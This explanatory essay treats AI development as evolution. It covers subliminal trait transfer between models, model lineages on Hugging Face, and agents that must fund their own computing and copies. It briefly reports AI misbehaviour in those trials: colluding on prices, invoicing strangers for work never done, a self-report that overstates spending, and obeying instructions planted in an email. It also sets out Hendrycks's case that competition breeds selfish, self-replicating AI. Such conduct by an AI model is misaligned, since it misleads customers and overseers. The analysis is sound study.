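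Tang, Anand and Paulo found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that the effect can cross between unrelated models, though much more weakly. They gave small teacher models a preference for an animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated. The table shows how often a student had a stronger preference for the animal than all the comparison students, which were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

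| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. When the researchers made new lists with the same frequencies, those lists passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in one group of models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another. Students may also pick up traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

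Bacteria can pass genes to neighbours that are not their offspring, sometimes to other species, and distillation similarly passes traits between model lineages. But a student model gets only examples of behaviour and has to adjust its own weights to match them, whereas a bacterium receives a working piece of DNA.

Reusing code and data is closer to how bacteria share genes, because the piece moves intact. Two models with no common ancestor may share a training program or a collection of text. Ordinary software borrows in the same way. Python took list comprehensions, a compact way of writing lists, from Haskell, although it doesn't descend from it. Such borrowing makes it harder to draw a family tree, because a shared feature may not come from a common ancestor. Crafa (2015), in *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, found counterparts for many parts of Darwinian evolution in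 the history of programming languages, but also critical problems with the comparison.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest attempt to draw such trees. It covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers can name a model's parent in a tag, and uses those tags to link parents to children. Some lines of descent run for nearly 40 generations. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. The base model has 18 children, but only two of them have children.

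Laufer and colleagues measured how similar two related models were by comparing their metadata, the short record that lists a model's licence, languages, task and so on. They counted the terms in each record, weighted rare terms more heavily, and calculated how closely the two sets of counts matched. For this analysis they studied only fine-tunes and left out merges, so that each model had a single parent.

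Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random, so the records show heredity. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If each child changed a random tenth of its parent's traits, it would match its parent on 90 per cent of them and its sibling on about 81 per cent. But if both children changed the same three of ten traits in the same way, and each also changed a different one of the others, each would match its parent on six traits and its sibling on eight. Laufer and colleagues concluded that mutation in these families is fast and directed.

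The changes had clear directions:

- Licences changed in 15 per cent of parent-child pairs, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones. Some of these changes may break the terms of the parent's licence.
- Children listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes ran strongly towards English.
- A parent's documentation was about twice as long as its child's. About 30 per cent of derived models had documentation containing a phrase that marks automatically generated text.
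- Tasks changed in 23 per cent of pairs. A single ordering accounts for 95 per cent of these changes, running roughly from extracting features from data, through translating and generating text, to classification and learning by trial and error.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are changing in response to environmental pressures, such as demand for products in English. That may be true, but the changes occur between parent and child, so they belong in the second (transmission) term of the Price equation, not the selection term. Permissive licences could spread because developers switch to them when they release fine-tuned models, even if permissively licensed models had fewer children than others. Detecting selection would require comparing how many descendants models with each licence leave.

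The metadata also only describes a model and isn't part of it. A "mutation" may just be a different word typed into a form, and siblings may look alike because their developers used the same template. The trees depend on developers naming each model's parent, which they do for fewer than 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025).

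### Ancestry in weights and behaviour

The pattern is reversed in the weights. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined 176 language models from 16 families in *Witness Overlap*. They subtracted each parent's weights from its child's to find the direction training had moved the child. Siblings had moved in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.023, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If two people leave the same house and walk a mile, one north and the other east, they end up 1.4 miles apart, farther from each other than from the house. Siblings that have changed by similar amounts are likewise farther from each other than from their parent.

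Both results can be right, because developers may give similar labels to models they have trained for different purposes. The second result also does not show that the changes in the weights are random. One developer may train for mathematics and another for medicine, and among billions of weights, two deliberate changes can easily point in unrelated directions.

Li and colleagues used this geometry to work out which of two related models was the parent, and their answers matched the declared ancestry 95 per cent of the time. Ogawa and colleagues tried to recover ancestry without using the weights. They grew 25 small family trees of models, so that they knew the true ancestry, and used only the probabilities that each model gave to examples from the training data. They picked the right parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent or less by chance.

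Models from the same family also tend to write alike. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared models by the single words, or pieces of words, that they produced. A model's closest match belonged to the same documented family 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes a tree, built from models' behaviour, that generally matches their known history, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, two generations of Meta's models. But Meta trained Llama 3 from scratch, so its resemblance to Llama 2 can't have come from inherited weights.

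### What counts as an individual?

*Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) points out that in non-biological evolution, the things that replicate may be ill defined or may not replicate in a Darwinian way. In AI, at least four things could count as the replicator, and what we conclude about heredity depends on which one we choose.

| Individual | Its offspring | Is there heredity? |
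|---|---|---|
| A running copy | Another copy started from the same file | Almost perfect, but lessons from use are lost unless someone saves them |
| A set of weights | A fine-tune or a merged model | Strong |
| A product line | A new line based on it | Possible through shared data, code and staff, but not necessarily through weights |
| A developer's method | The same method in use elsewhere | Exact for copied code, looser for know-how |

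A company can start a thousand more copies of a popular model when customers arrive and shut them down when the customers leave, so the mix of running copies shifts towards the models people use most. But a running copy, like one of Butler's sterile ants, doesn't produce the next one, since both come from a stored file. If a copy finds a clever way to please a customer, later copies won't have it unless someone saves it as notes or training data.

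If we count a set of weights as the individual, each individual is a stored file. It can have many children with different traits, and those children can have children of their own, so this choice best fits Lewontin's conditions.

A product line such as Llama can have a lot of continuity even if no version inherits weights from an earlier one. Its developer may reuse data, code and staff for each version but train the weights from scratch. Laufer and colleagues put even two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 in separate families, because neither is a fine-tune of the other. A new version also usually replaces the old one, much as a firm replaces a routine, so the line changes without reproducing.

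Methods can spread between unrelated families of models. One example is the adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains instead of changing the whole model. Horwitz and colleagues report that about half the models derived from an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, used adapters, compared with the great majority of those derived from newer models such as Flux and Llama 3. A method can spread like this even while developers delete most of the weights they make with it, just as a business routine can outlast the firm that invented it.

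### Are downloads a measure of fitness?

Downloads are a poor count of a model's copies. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that any request for a model's files counts as a download, including repeated requests from automated tests. A company that downloads a model once and runs it on thousands of machines adds only one download. Wu and colleagues found that downloads correlate only moderately with Hugging Face's other measure of popularity, the number of users who "like" a model (0.36 across 66,909 models).

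A popular model may also have few children. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to fit on smaller machines, are much less likely than fine-tunes to have children.

Lambert and Brand also counted new derivatives, which come closer to offspring. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Llama's peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and fell to 11 per cent. The ranking by usage is different. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, reported how much text the ten most used open models processed each month. By January 2026 DeepSeek had the largest share, at 31 per cent, and the share of Meta, which makes Llama, had fallen from 37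 per cent a year earlier to zero. People were still making new derivatives of Llama after it had dropped out of this ranking.

A company that keeps a model's weights secret can use its sales to pay for more running copies and perhaps for the next version. But however well the model sells, outsiders cannot fine-tune their own copies because they never receive the weights. They may still train other models on its answers.

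The most downloaded models are not always the best, so downloads may not show which traits the market favours. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) report that about 0.0015 per cent of models receive 95 per cent of all downloads. They evaluated more than 2,000 models from four families and found little-used fine-tunes in every family that beat the popular versions. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, one scored 96.0 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, against 83.2 per cent for the popular version. The gap is large, though some of these fine-tunes may have been trained on similar problems.

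A model's download count depends on more than how well it works. Over 90 per cent of these overlooked models had no documentation of the performance that made them stand out. Wu and colleagues found that popular models tend to have longer descriptions and more code examples. Good documentation may help people find a model, or well-known developers may write more of it.

### Passing on what a model has learned

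*Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* explains why genes don't carry traits an animal acquires during its life, using the familiar example of an animal that stretches its neck to reach leaves. For its young to inherit a longer neck, its DNA would have to change to match the change in its body. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. A neural network doesn't need this extra step, because training changes the same weights that developers copy.

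*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare how fast a population adapts with and without this kind of inheritance. The model has two states of the environment and two actions, and only individuals that take the right action for the state leave offspring. Suppose that each seed can grow only in wet years or only in dry years. A lineage then does best in the long run if its share of wet-year seeds equals the chance of a wet year. If that chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, a lineage that already makes 80 per cent wet-year seeds will grow by about 21 per cent a generation relative to one that makes equal numbers of each. If it starts as one plant in a million, it needs about 72 generations to make up half the population. If no such plant exists, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation.

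Suppose the other plants can learn and pass on what they learn, and each generation closes a fifth of the remaining gap between 50 and 80 per cent. After eleven generations, more than nine-tenths of the original gap has closed, even if no plant started with the right mixture. As the lineages become more alike, selection has less variation to act on, and learning accounts for most of the remaining improvement.

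Lo and Zhao then let the lineage produce several variants in each generation, and an outside evaluator chooses the best for further learning. More variants speed up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, ten variants add about three times as much to the rate of adaptation as one variant does, and a hundred add about five times as much. If the evaluator has the wrong target, extra variants only bring the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while the population's measured score keeps rising. Natural selection acts on real results, so it can correct the error, but this may take a long time.

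In these calculations, learning always moves towards the target and every variant is at least a small improvement. Real fine-tunes are less reliable. Kahana and colleagues found that most of the models people upload are poor or broken. In the Llama family, a fine-tune picked at random scored 60 per cent on a broad set of tests, compared with 71 per cent for the best official version. Some developers were probably aiming at something the tests didn't measure, but directed variation clearly still produces many poor models for selection to remove.

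Inheriting what a parent learned can be a handicap. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) evolved simulated soft robots that practised moving. Some offspring received the control settings their parent had learned, while others received only the settings the parent was born with, slightly mutated. Offspring with the learned settings did worse only when changes in the environment were unpredictable and demanded conflicting behaviour, as when the goal switched sides every generation. Once the robots had a sensor showing the goal's direction, inheriting the learned settings helped again.

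A model fine-tuned to give one customer short, blunt answers may be a bad starting point for a customer who wants long, gentle ones. A developer can avoid this problem by returning to the base model, whereas an animal breeder can't return to an ancestor that has died. But the second customer's model then gains nothing from the first round of fine-tuning. Only 7 per cent of downloads are of models two or more steps of derivation from their origin, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), so most downloads are of models that have had little chance to accumulate improvements through repeated fine-tuning.

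Improvements can also reach later models through training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* notes that developers increasingly use language models to generate training data for better ones. A new base model trained on such data could inherit traits from a model that nobody fine-tuned.

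## What happened when AI agents had to pay for their own computing?

A model on Hugging Face has descendants when developers choose to build on it, whether or not it earns anything. On Spore.fun, which opened to the public on 25 December 2024, AI agents had to raise money for their own running costs. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing for cryptocurrency, built the agents. An agent that raised enough would have offspring, and one that didn't would shut down for good.

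Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the experiment for four months. They collected 17,214 posts that the first agent wrote on the social network X, traced the agents' transactions on a public blockchain and interviewed the developers.

### Thirteen descendants and one survivor

All the agents used the same language model. They could inherit only a file of settings, such as how often to post and how to word prompts. When an agent reproduced, a routine copied its file, changed some of the settings at random and started a new agent with its own wallet.

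Each agent raised money by issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly in the hope that its price will rise. The agent promoted its token on X and paid for its computing out of the token's treasury. If the token was valued at $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If the token didn't reach that target within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent had to destroy itself, and any remaining money went into a common fund.

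An agent's valuation is the latest token price multiplied by the number of tokens, so an agent valued at $500,000 doesn't necessarily have $500,000. If there are a billion tokens and the last buyer paid a twentieth of a cent for each, the valuation is $500,000 even if that buyer spent only ten dollars.

The first agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve, and the family grew for one more generation before it shrank:

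| Generation | Agents born | Births per agent in the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

On 18 May 2025, the original agent was still running, but all 13 of its descendants were dead. The surviving agent's token was valued at $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

Trading bots did much of the early damage. The blockchain is public, so anyone could watch the wallets that paid for new launches. Bots known as snipers bought up a new agent's tokens as soon as they went on sale, when they were cheapest. This shut out ordinary buyers and drained the money the agent needed for trading. Hu and Rong say snipers wiped out "Generation 1", which must mean an early batch of launches, since the original agent outlived the rest.

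The developers stepped in twice. They first had the parent spread its money over seven possible launches and keep the one snipers had touched least. Genuine buyers complained that this was a swindle announced in advance. The developers then had the parent try launches one after another, abandon any with suspicious early trading, and publish a token's address only once the buyers looked real.

Hu and Rong compare this arms race with the one in Tierra, although people wrote and installed Spore.fun's defences, while Tierra's arose by mutation. In the Price equation, the improvement from Spore.fun's defences counts as change between parent and offspring, even though it may have saved more agents than any inherited setting did.

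### Did the inherited settings matter?

Spore.fun appeared to meet Lewontin's conditions. The agents' settings varied, offspring inherited them from their parents, and some agents reproduced while others died without offspring. But it is still uncertain whether the settings had anything to do with which agents reproduced.

The early history of Adam and Eve suggests that the agents' settings had little to do with their success. Buyers put a lot of money into both tokens almost as soon as they went on sale, before either agent had much time to post. One of the developers recalled that the market was "so hot" at the time. Buyers may simply have wanted a token from the first children of a famous agent. Fame can pass from parent to offspring, so successful agents might have successful children without any trait evolving, even if every setting were useless.

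Hu and Rong concluded that hype affected the agents' fitness more strongly than any trait in their original design. That fits the story of Adam and Eve, but Hu and Rong didn't measure these effects. They chose not to define fitness in advance, and they didn't compare the settings of agents that reproduced with those of agents that failed. They also didn't test whether offspring performed more like their own parents than like other agents. A direct test would be to launch many agents on the same day with randomly assigned settings and see which tokens rose. Fourteen agents, launched at different times in a volatile market, are too few to settle the question afterwards.

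Only the first agent survived, so the population ended with the settings it had started with, unless someone had changed them during the run. Hu and Rong acknowledge that five generations showed no open-ended evolution, but the run also left no lasting inherited change, because the mutations were lost with the 13 descendants that carried them.

Adam and Eve came to differ, though they had identical settings. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their offspring, Adam posted that its children should have no features for human interaction, while Eve welcomed the proposal. Hu and Rong trace the split to each agent's memory, which stored every reply and mention it received on X. They describe the posts as the output of a language model working from two different records, with no conscious preference involved. Trolls exploited the same memory by repeating an insult until an agent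 started to echo it.

A difference in memory is not necessarily heritable. Hu and Rong describe a routine that copied settings and mention no step that copied memories. It was a person, Tong, who then turned the difference between Adam and Eve into a difference between their lineages. Under Tong's plan, Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers, and Eve's would accept proposals from the public.

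People also did much of the selecting, because their purchases pushed a token over the threshold. Most of them presumably wanted to make money and didn't care which settings they were helping to spread. Darwin described how an owner of pointers altered the breed in the same unintended way.

### Automaton's claims and its bills

Spore.fun's agents got their money from speculation. The agents in Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source project that Sigil Wen launched in February 2026, are supposed to earn theirs from "honest work that others voluntarily pay for". Each agent, called an automaton, has a cryptocurrency wallet and buys its own computing. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops tasks that can wait. When the balance reaches zero, the automaton stops running. A successful automaton reproduces by renting another server, putting money in a child's wallet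 and writing the child's first instructions.

Conway Research calls the automaton the first AI that can earn its own existence, replicate and evolve without a human. That is the software's purpose, but evidence that any automaton has done this is much harder to find. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of automatons were running but was vague about which of their strategies made money, explaining that an agent with a profitable method would keep it quiet, as a human trader would. Wen also expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well.

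The same interview contains better evidence about costs. Wen was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and had reached the limit on several personal credit cards. An agent that runs on its creator's credit card isn't yet covering its own costs. The subsidy also weakens selection, because it keeps agents running whether or not they earn money.

MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported that more than 18,000 automatons had registered within days. But anyone can start one by running a few commands, so we can't tell from the total how many were started by profitable automatons. Speculators' interest also drove a token named after the project to a valuation above $11 million, but that doesn't measure the automatons' income. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains how an automaton is meant to earn a living but, like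 the other accounts, gives no figure for what one has earned.

According to ForkLog, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, complained that such agents were producing "slop" instead of solving useful problems. He offered no figures either, but if he is right, customers have little reason to pay.

Even a profitable automaton might pass on little of what made it profitable. It writes new instructions for its child, and these may not describe the method that worked. Automatons also check the project's code repository for new versions and decide whether to install them. An improvement published there can spread to thousands of agents in a day, including ones that have never earned any money. The population then improves without selection, as it did when the owner raised every program's setting.

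### Six agents with $600 each

A better-documented trial began in Japan in March 2026. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) set up six agents whose purpose was to keep themselves going, and gave each one $600. Two used Anthropic's Claude, two Google's Gemini, one OpenAI's GPT and one a small model that ran locally. Every call to a model cost money, and an agent that spent its last dollar would stop.

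The first agent, sami, nearly ran out of money because the system woke it every five minutes to look for something to do. In *Week 1*, a post the agent published, sami openlife (2026) reported that 85 per cent of its spending went on waking, finding no tasks and going back to sleep. The researchers then lengthened the interval between wakings.

None of the six agents earned enough to continue. On 9 May the researchers put them on an allowance of $15 a day, without which the experiment would have ended. Masumori and colleagues say the agents failed because their software wasn't good enough for long, self-directed work and because the internet offers an agent almost no way to earn money. Websites are built for human users, and phone checks, unstable logins and puzzles that screen out bots get in an agent's way. Researchers had to create accounts for the agents and repair faults, so even the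 little the agents did earn depended on unpaid human help.

In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a collection of sami's essays. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned. By 2 August the total had reached $30 from six sales, three of them to the same reader (samiopenlife, 2026, *What It's Like When the Third One Sells*). The $30 would cover two days of the allowance.

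The agent's own figures need careful reading because they differ from the researchers'. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife) lists a $50 payment for building a bot in the second week. The researchers may have left that out because they had arranged the job, but neither account explains the difference. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, so it looks like a daily budget multiplied by the number of days rather than a sum of real expenses. The researchers reported an allowance half that size.

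The researchers were paying for all six agents, but Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeated a claim from X that five of them had run out of money while sami supported itself by freelancing.

OpenLife's agents do not reproduce, so the trial can't show whether they would evolve. It tests whether an agent can take in more than it spends, which has to come first. Masumori and colleagues noticed that a language model that solves assigned problems well is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep it going. A self-funding agent needs both abilities, while an employee can do well just by solving assigned problems.

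The sales also suggest a limit on how many agents could earn money this way. In its first week, sami's news summaries drew no more than three views each, while an essay about its own existence drew over 200. Readers seem to have been curious about an unusual author. If so, a hundred copies of sami writing about their own existence would compete for the same curiosity.

### Can an agent find paying customers?

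Agents can make money in a simulation. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, puts them in charge of a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average of $11,182, partly by breaking price agreements with its rivals. But the simulation supplies the customers, and finding customers has been the hardest part of most real trials.

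A shop inside an office is similar to the simulated case because its customers work in the building. Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of one in 2025. At first it ran the shop badly. Someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

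In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and revised instructions, and found that it usually set prices that left a profit margin. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the company credited the tools and procedures more than the AI "chief executive" it had put over Claudius. One new procedure required Claudius to research a price before quoting it. A separate agent sold T-shirts and stress balls at margins above 40 per cent. This was directed variation, because people spotted the mistakes and designed the remedies. The shop also didn't have to survive on its takings while they worked.

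Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock and manages human employees. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it was down $62,000 after four months. Rent for those months accounts for $30,000 of that. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Many new shops lose money in their first months, so the result is better evidence of how much capital an agent would need before it could support itself than of how it would do in the long run.

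On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs started 15 online businesses, which pay no rent, for a test it calls *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three of the strongest public models ran five businesses each. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business began with $1,000, a bank account and a way to take payments, could not send unsolicited messages to strangers, and could get no human help. After 77 hours all 15 had lost money. The table's last column shows how long $1,000 would last if a model's businesses kept losing money at the same average rate.

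| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Days until $1,000 runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | 13 |

The model that sold nothing lost the least, mainly because it spent so little. If Andon Labs had let the businesses run until their money was gone, and they had kept losing it at the same rates, those with no customers would have outlived those with most of the sales. When no agent can earn more than it spends, a rule that removes bankrupt agents favours those that spend little because they do little. It might also remove an agent that was a few weeks away from finding its market.

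Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial with looser rules. Seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. The only payment was $5 that one agent, running on Grok 4.5, paid itself. Most agents spent much of the time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

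The agents spent about $360 of their own money, while the laboratory paid about $2,800 for their computing. If the agents had paid for the computing too, the average agent would have run out of money after about two days. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the laboratory had given one agent an existing phone app to promote, and the agent brought in no new revenue in 24 hours.

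Two of the seven agents sent invoices without having sold anything. The one running on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350, and the one running on Grok sent invoices totaling $81 after it reached its limit on emails. The researchers stopped both and cancelled the invoices. If one stranger had paid the Qwen agent's average invoice of $247, that agent would have had the highest income of the seven. A test that counts only income doesn't distinguish such a payment from one for useful work.

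Freelance work might suit an agent better, because the customer has already described the job. Earnings so far have been small. Sami bid for several jobs on a marketplace for agents and lost every one. In *I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks, 2 sales, $54* (Olivia, 2026), another agent reported making $54 from two sales of a pack of programming rules. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer's report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, or roughly ten cents a post.

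Despite these figures, Qu and colleagues conclude that for a range of tasks, an agent's pay would cover the cost of the model and its servers. They cite benchmarks in which agents complete paid work, including freelance projects. But they point out that most benchmarks give the agent one isolated task at a time. A self-funding agent also has to find the next customer, collect the money and pay for its computing when it has no work.

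### From breaking even to making copies

Qu and colleagues call an agent "self-sovereign" if it can keep itself running without people, and they describe four levels of progress toward that. At the first level, an agent can use tools, but a sponsor pays its bills. At the second, its expected revenue at least covers its spending on models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. At the third, it also starts new copies of itself faster than people or accidents shut them down. At the fourth, it can also change its own methods when markets or rules change.

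Most of the parts already exist. An agent can hold money in a cryptocurrency wallet, and some companies sell computing to anyone who pays from one. Besides the lack of evidence that agents can support themselves, Qu and colleagues list three remaining barriers:

- Websites ban automated accounts or demand proof of identity. Sami lost accounts on several sites this way.
- Strangers can trick an agent with a message that contains instructions. One OpenLife agent ran a command using a key from an unsolicited email before it had checked who the sender was.
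- Work that pays this month may not pay next month, and an agent that changes its methods in response to a few bad days may abandon something that works.

They still regard such agents as a near-term possibility. The trials suggest that earning revenue is the weakest part of that case, since a wallet and a rented server are no use to an agent until someone pays it.

Breaking even is also not enough for evolution. An agent that earns exactly what it spends can keep running but can't afford a copy, and sooner or later something will end it. The conditions for the second and third levels combine into a simple model:

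Copies per lifetime = (earnings − costs) / (price of a copy × daily chance of failure)

Earnings and costs are in dollars per day. The price of a copy includes its server, its accounts and its starting money. Failure means anything that stops the agent permanently, such as a ban, a theft or a fatal bug.

Suppose an agent earns $12 a day and spends $10. It saves $2 a day, so it can pay for a $50 copy every 25 days. If it has a 2% chance of failing each day, it lasts 50 days on average, which is long enough for two copies. An agent that earns $10.50 saves only 50 cents a day and needs 100 days to pay for a copy. It makes half a copy on average, so a population of such agents dies out even though each makes a profit.

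The dividing line is one copy per lifetime, and an agent must earn $11 a day to reach it. The extra dollar is the average daily cost of replacing agents that fail. In practice an agent must earn slightly more, because one that fails on day 24 loses the $48 it has saved. If only whole copies count, the agent that earns $12 a day leaves about 1.5 copies on average, and the one that earns $10.50 leaves about 0.15.

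Owners can also affect whether an agent's population grows. In one arrangement Qu and colleagues describe, each copy gives the developer part of its surplus. If the developer takes half of the $2, the agent leaves one copy instead of two and the population stops growing.

In the trials with usable figures, the agents earned less than their costs, so under the model they could not have paid for any copies of themselves. Spore.fun's agents did multiply, but with investors' money. The badly run firms in Blume and Easley's examples survived in much the same way, for as long as the people who believed in them had money.

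### What happens when the market fills up

If agents did begin to earn $12 a day, they would not all go on earning it. Suppose that each agent can do at most $12 worth of work a day, and that customers will spend no more than $12,000 a day between them. The first thousand agents can all be fully employed. After that, they have to share the work:

| Number of agents | Earnings per agent | Copies per lifetime |
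|---|---|---|
| 500 | $12.00 | 2 |
| 1,000 | $12.00 | 2 |
| 1,091 | $11.00 | 1 |
| 1,143 | $10.50 | 0.5 |
| 1,200 | $10.00 | 0 |

The population grows by about 2 per cent a day until it reaches a thousand, then grows more slowly and settles at about 1,091. Each agent still makes a dollar a day more than it spends, but replacing the agents that fail uses up the whole surplus.

Suppose one agent finds a way to run on $9.50 a day and its copies inherit the method. While there is plenty of work, it leaves 2.5 copies and the others leave 2, so its share of the population rises, but the ordinary agents multiply too. In the full market, it leaves 1.5 copies while the others leave one. Its descendants crowd the market further, until there are about 1,143 agents, each earning $10.50 a day. The efficient agents then leave one copy each and the ordinary ones half a copy, so the number of ordinary agents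 halves about every ten weeks. Selection favored the efficient agents from the start, but the ordinary ones died out only because the market became crowded.

All this depends on the cheaper method passing to the thrifty agent's own copies and not to everyone else's.

The model also leaves out competitors that don't have to fund themselves. A company can run the same language model, sign up for accounts in its own name and restart an agent that crashes. Suppose this cuts the chance of permanent failure from 0.02 to 0.002 a day. A company's agent then needs $10.10 a day to cover its costs and its eventual replacement, while a self-funding agent needs $11 a day. If the company's agents crowd the market until every agent earns $10.50 a day, the self-funding agents die out, and the company makes 40 cents a day on each of its own.

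## Does competition between AI developers make AI systems selfish?

Few AI agents pay their own way, so competing companies and governments still decide which AI systems to build, copy and keep. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition will tend to make AI systems selfish.

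### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build systems that aren't.

To show that natural selection applies to AI, Hendrycks goes through Lewontin's conditions:

- Variation. An army, an advertising firm and a family need different things from an AI system, so there will be many kinds of system.
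- Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention. Developers adapt earlier systems, train new ones to imitate old ones, and reuse designs and data even when they start from scratch.
- Differential fitness. People copy some systems more than others. A system may spread because it is accurate or cheap, but also because it only appears useful or because its owner finds it hard to switch off.

The family trees on Hugging Face support the claims about variation and heredity. They are weaker evidence about fitness, since they don't show whether a model's traits explain how many descendants it has.

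Hendrycks expects competition to select which AI systems spread. He imagines companies that give their agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking the law. That agent can do everything a law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when nobody is likely to notice. Rivals that don't copy this approach fall behind. Companies also stop checking an agent's work after months without mistakes, because checking costs money. Armies face similar pressure from other armies.

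The profit from breaking the law depends on enforcement. Suppose an agent makes an extra $1,000 each time it misleads a customer, and its owner pays a fine of $20,000 whenever a regulator finds out. If the regulator detects 2 per cent of cases, the fine averages $400 per case and the owner gains $600 on average. If it detects 6 per cent, the fine averages $1,200 and the owner loses $200. Competition favours the honest agent only if enforcement is strong enough to make deception unprofitable.

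Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Large language models learned skills that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. Each step gave developers more capable systems that they understood less well. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish.

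Natural selection has also produced a lot of helpful behaviour, so Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms might protect people:

- Reciprocity. Animals help others that are likely to return the favour. An AI system far more capable than any person might gain little from people's help.
- Kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the gene too. AI systems have much more in common with one another than with people, so they would tend to favour one another.
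- Group selection. Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete groups whose members don't. Groups that include people would benefit only if people added something that AI systems lacked.
- Morality. A very intelligent system might work out what is right. To rely on this, we would have to assume that moral truths exist and reason can find them, that they are good for humans, and that the system would act on them.

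The point about reciprocity applies only once AI systems no longer need people. Until then, people supply the electricity, the computers and the money, and can withhold them.

### What does "selfish" mean here?

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others. For an AI system, that information could be its weights, code or design. The behaviour doesn't require selfish intention. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no plan when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host.

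A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic if we consider the individual bee. Hendrycks points out that the bee is selfish if we consider the information it carries, because the relatives it saves share much of it. For the same reason, he calls AI systems selfish if they help one another but not humans.

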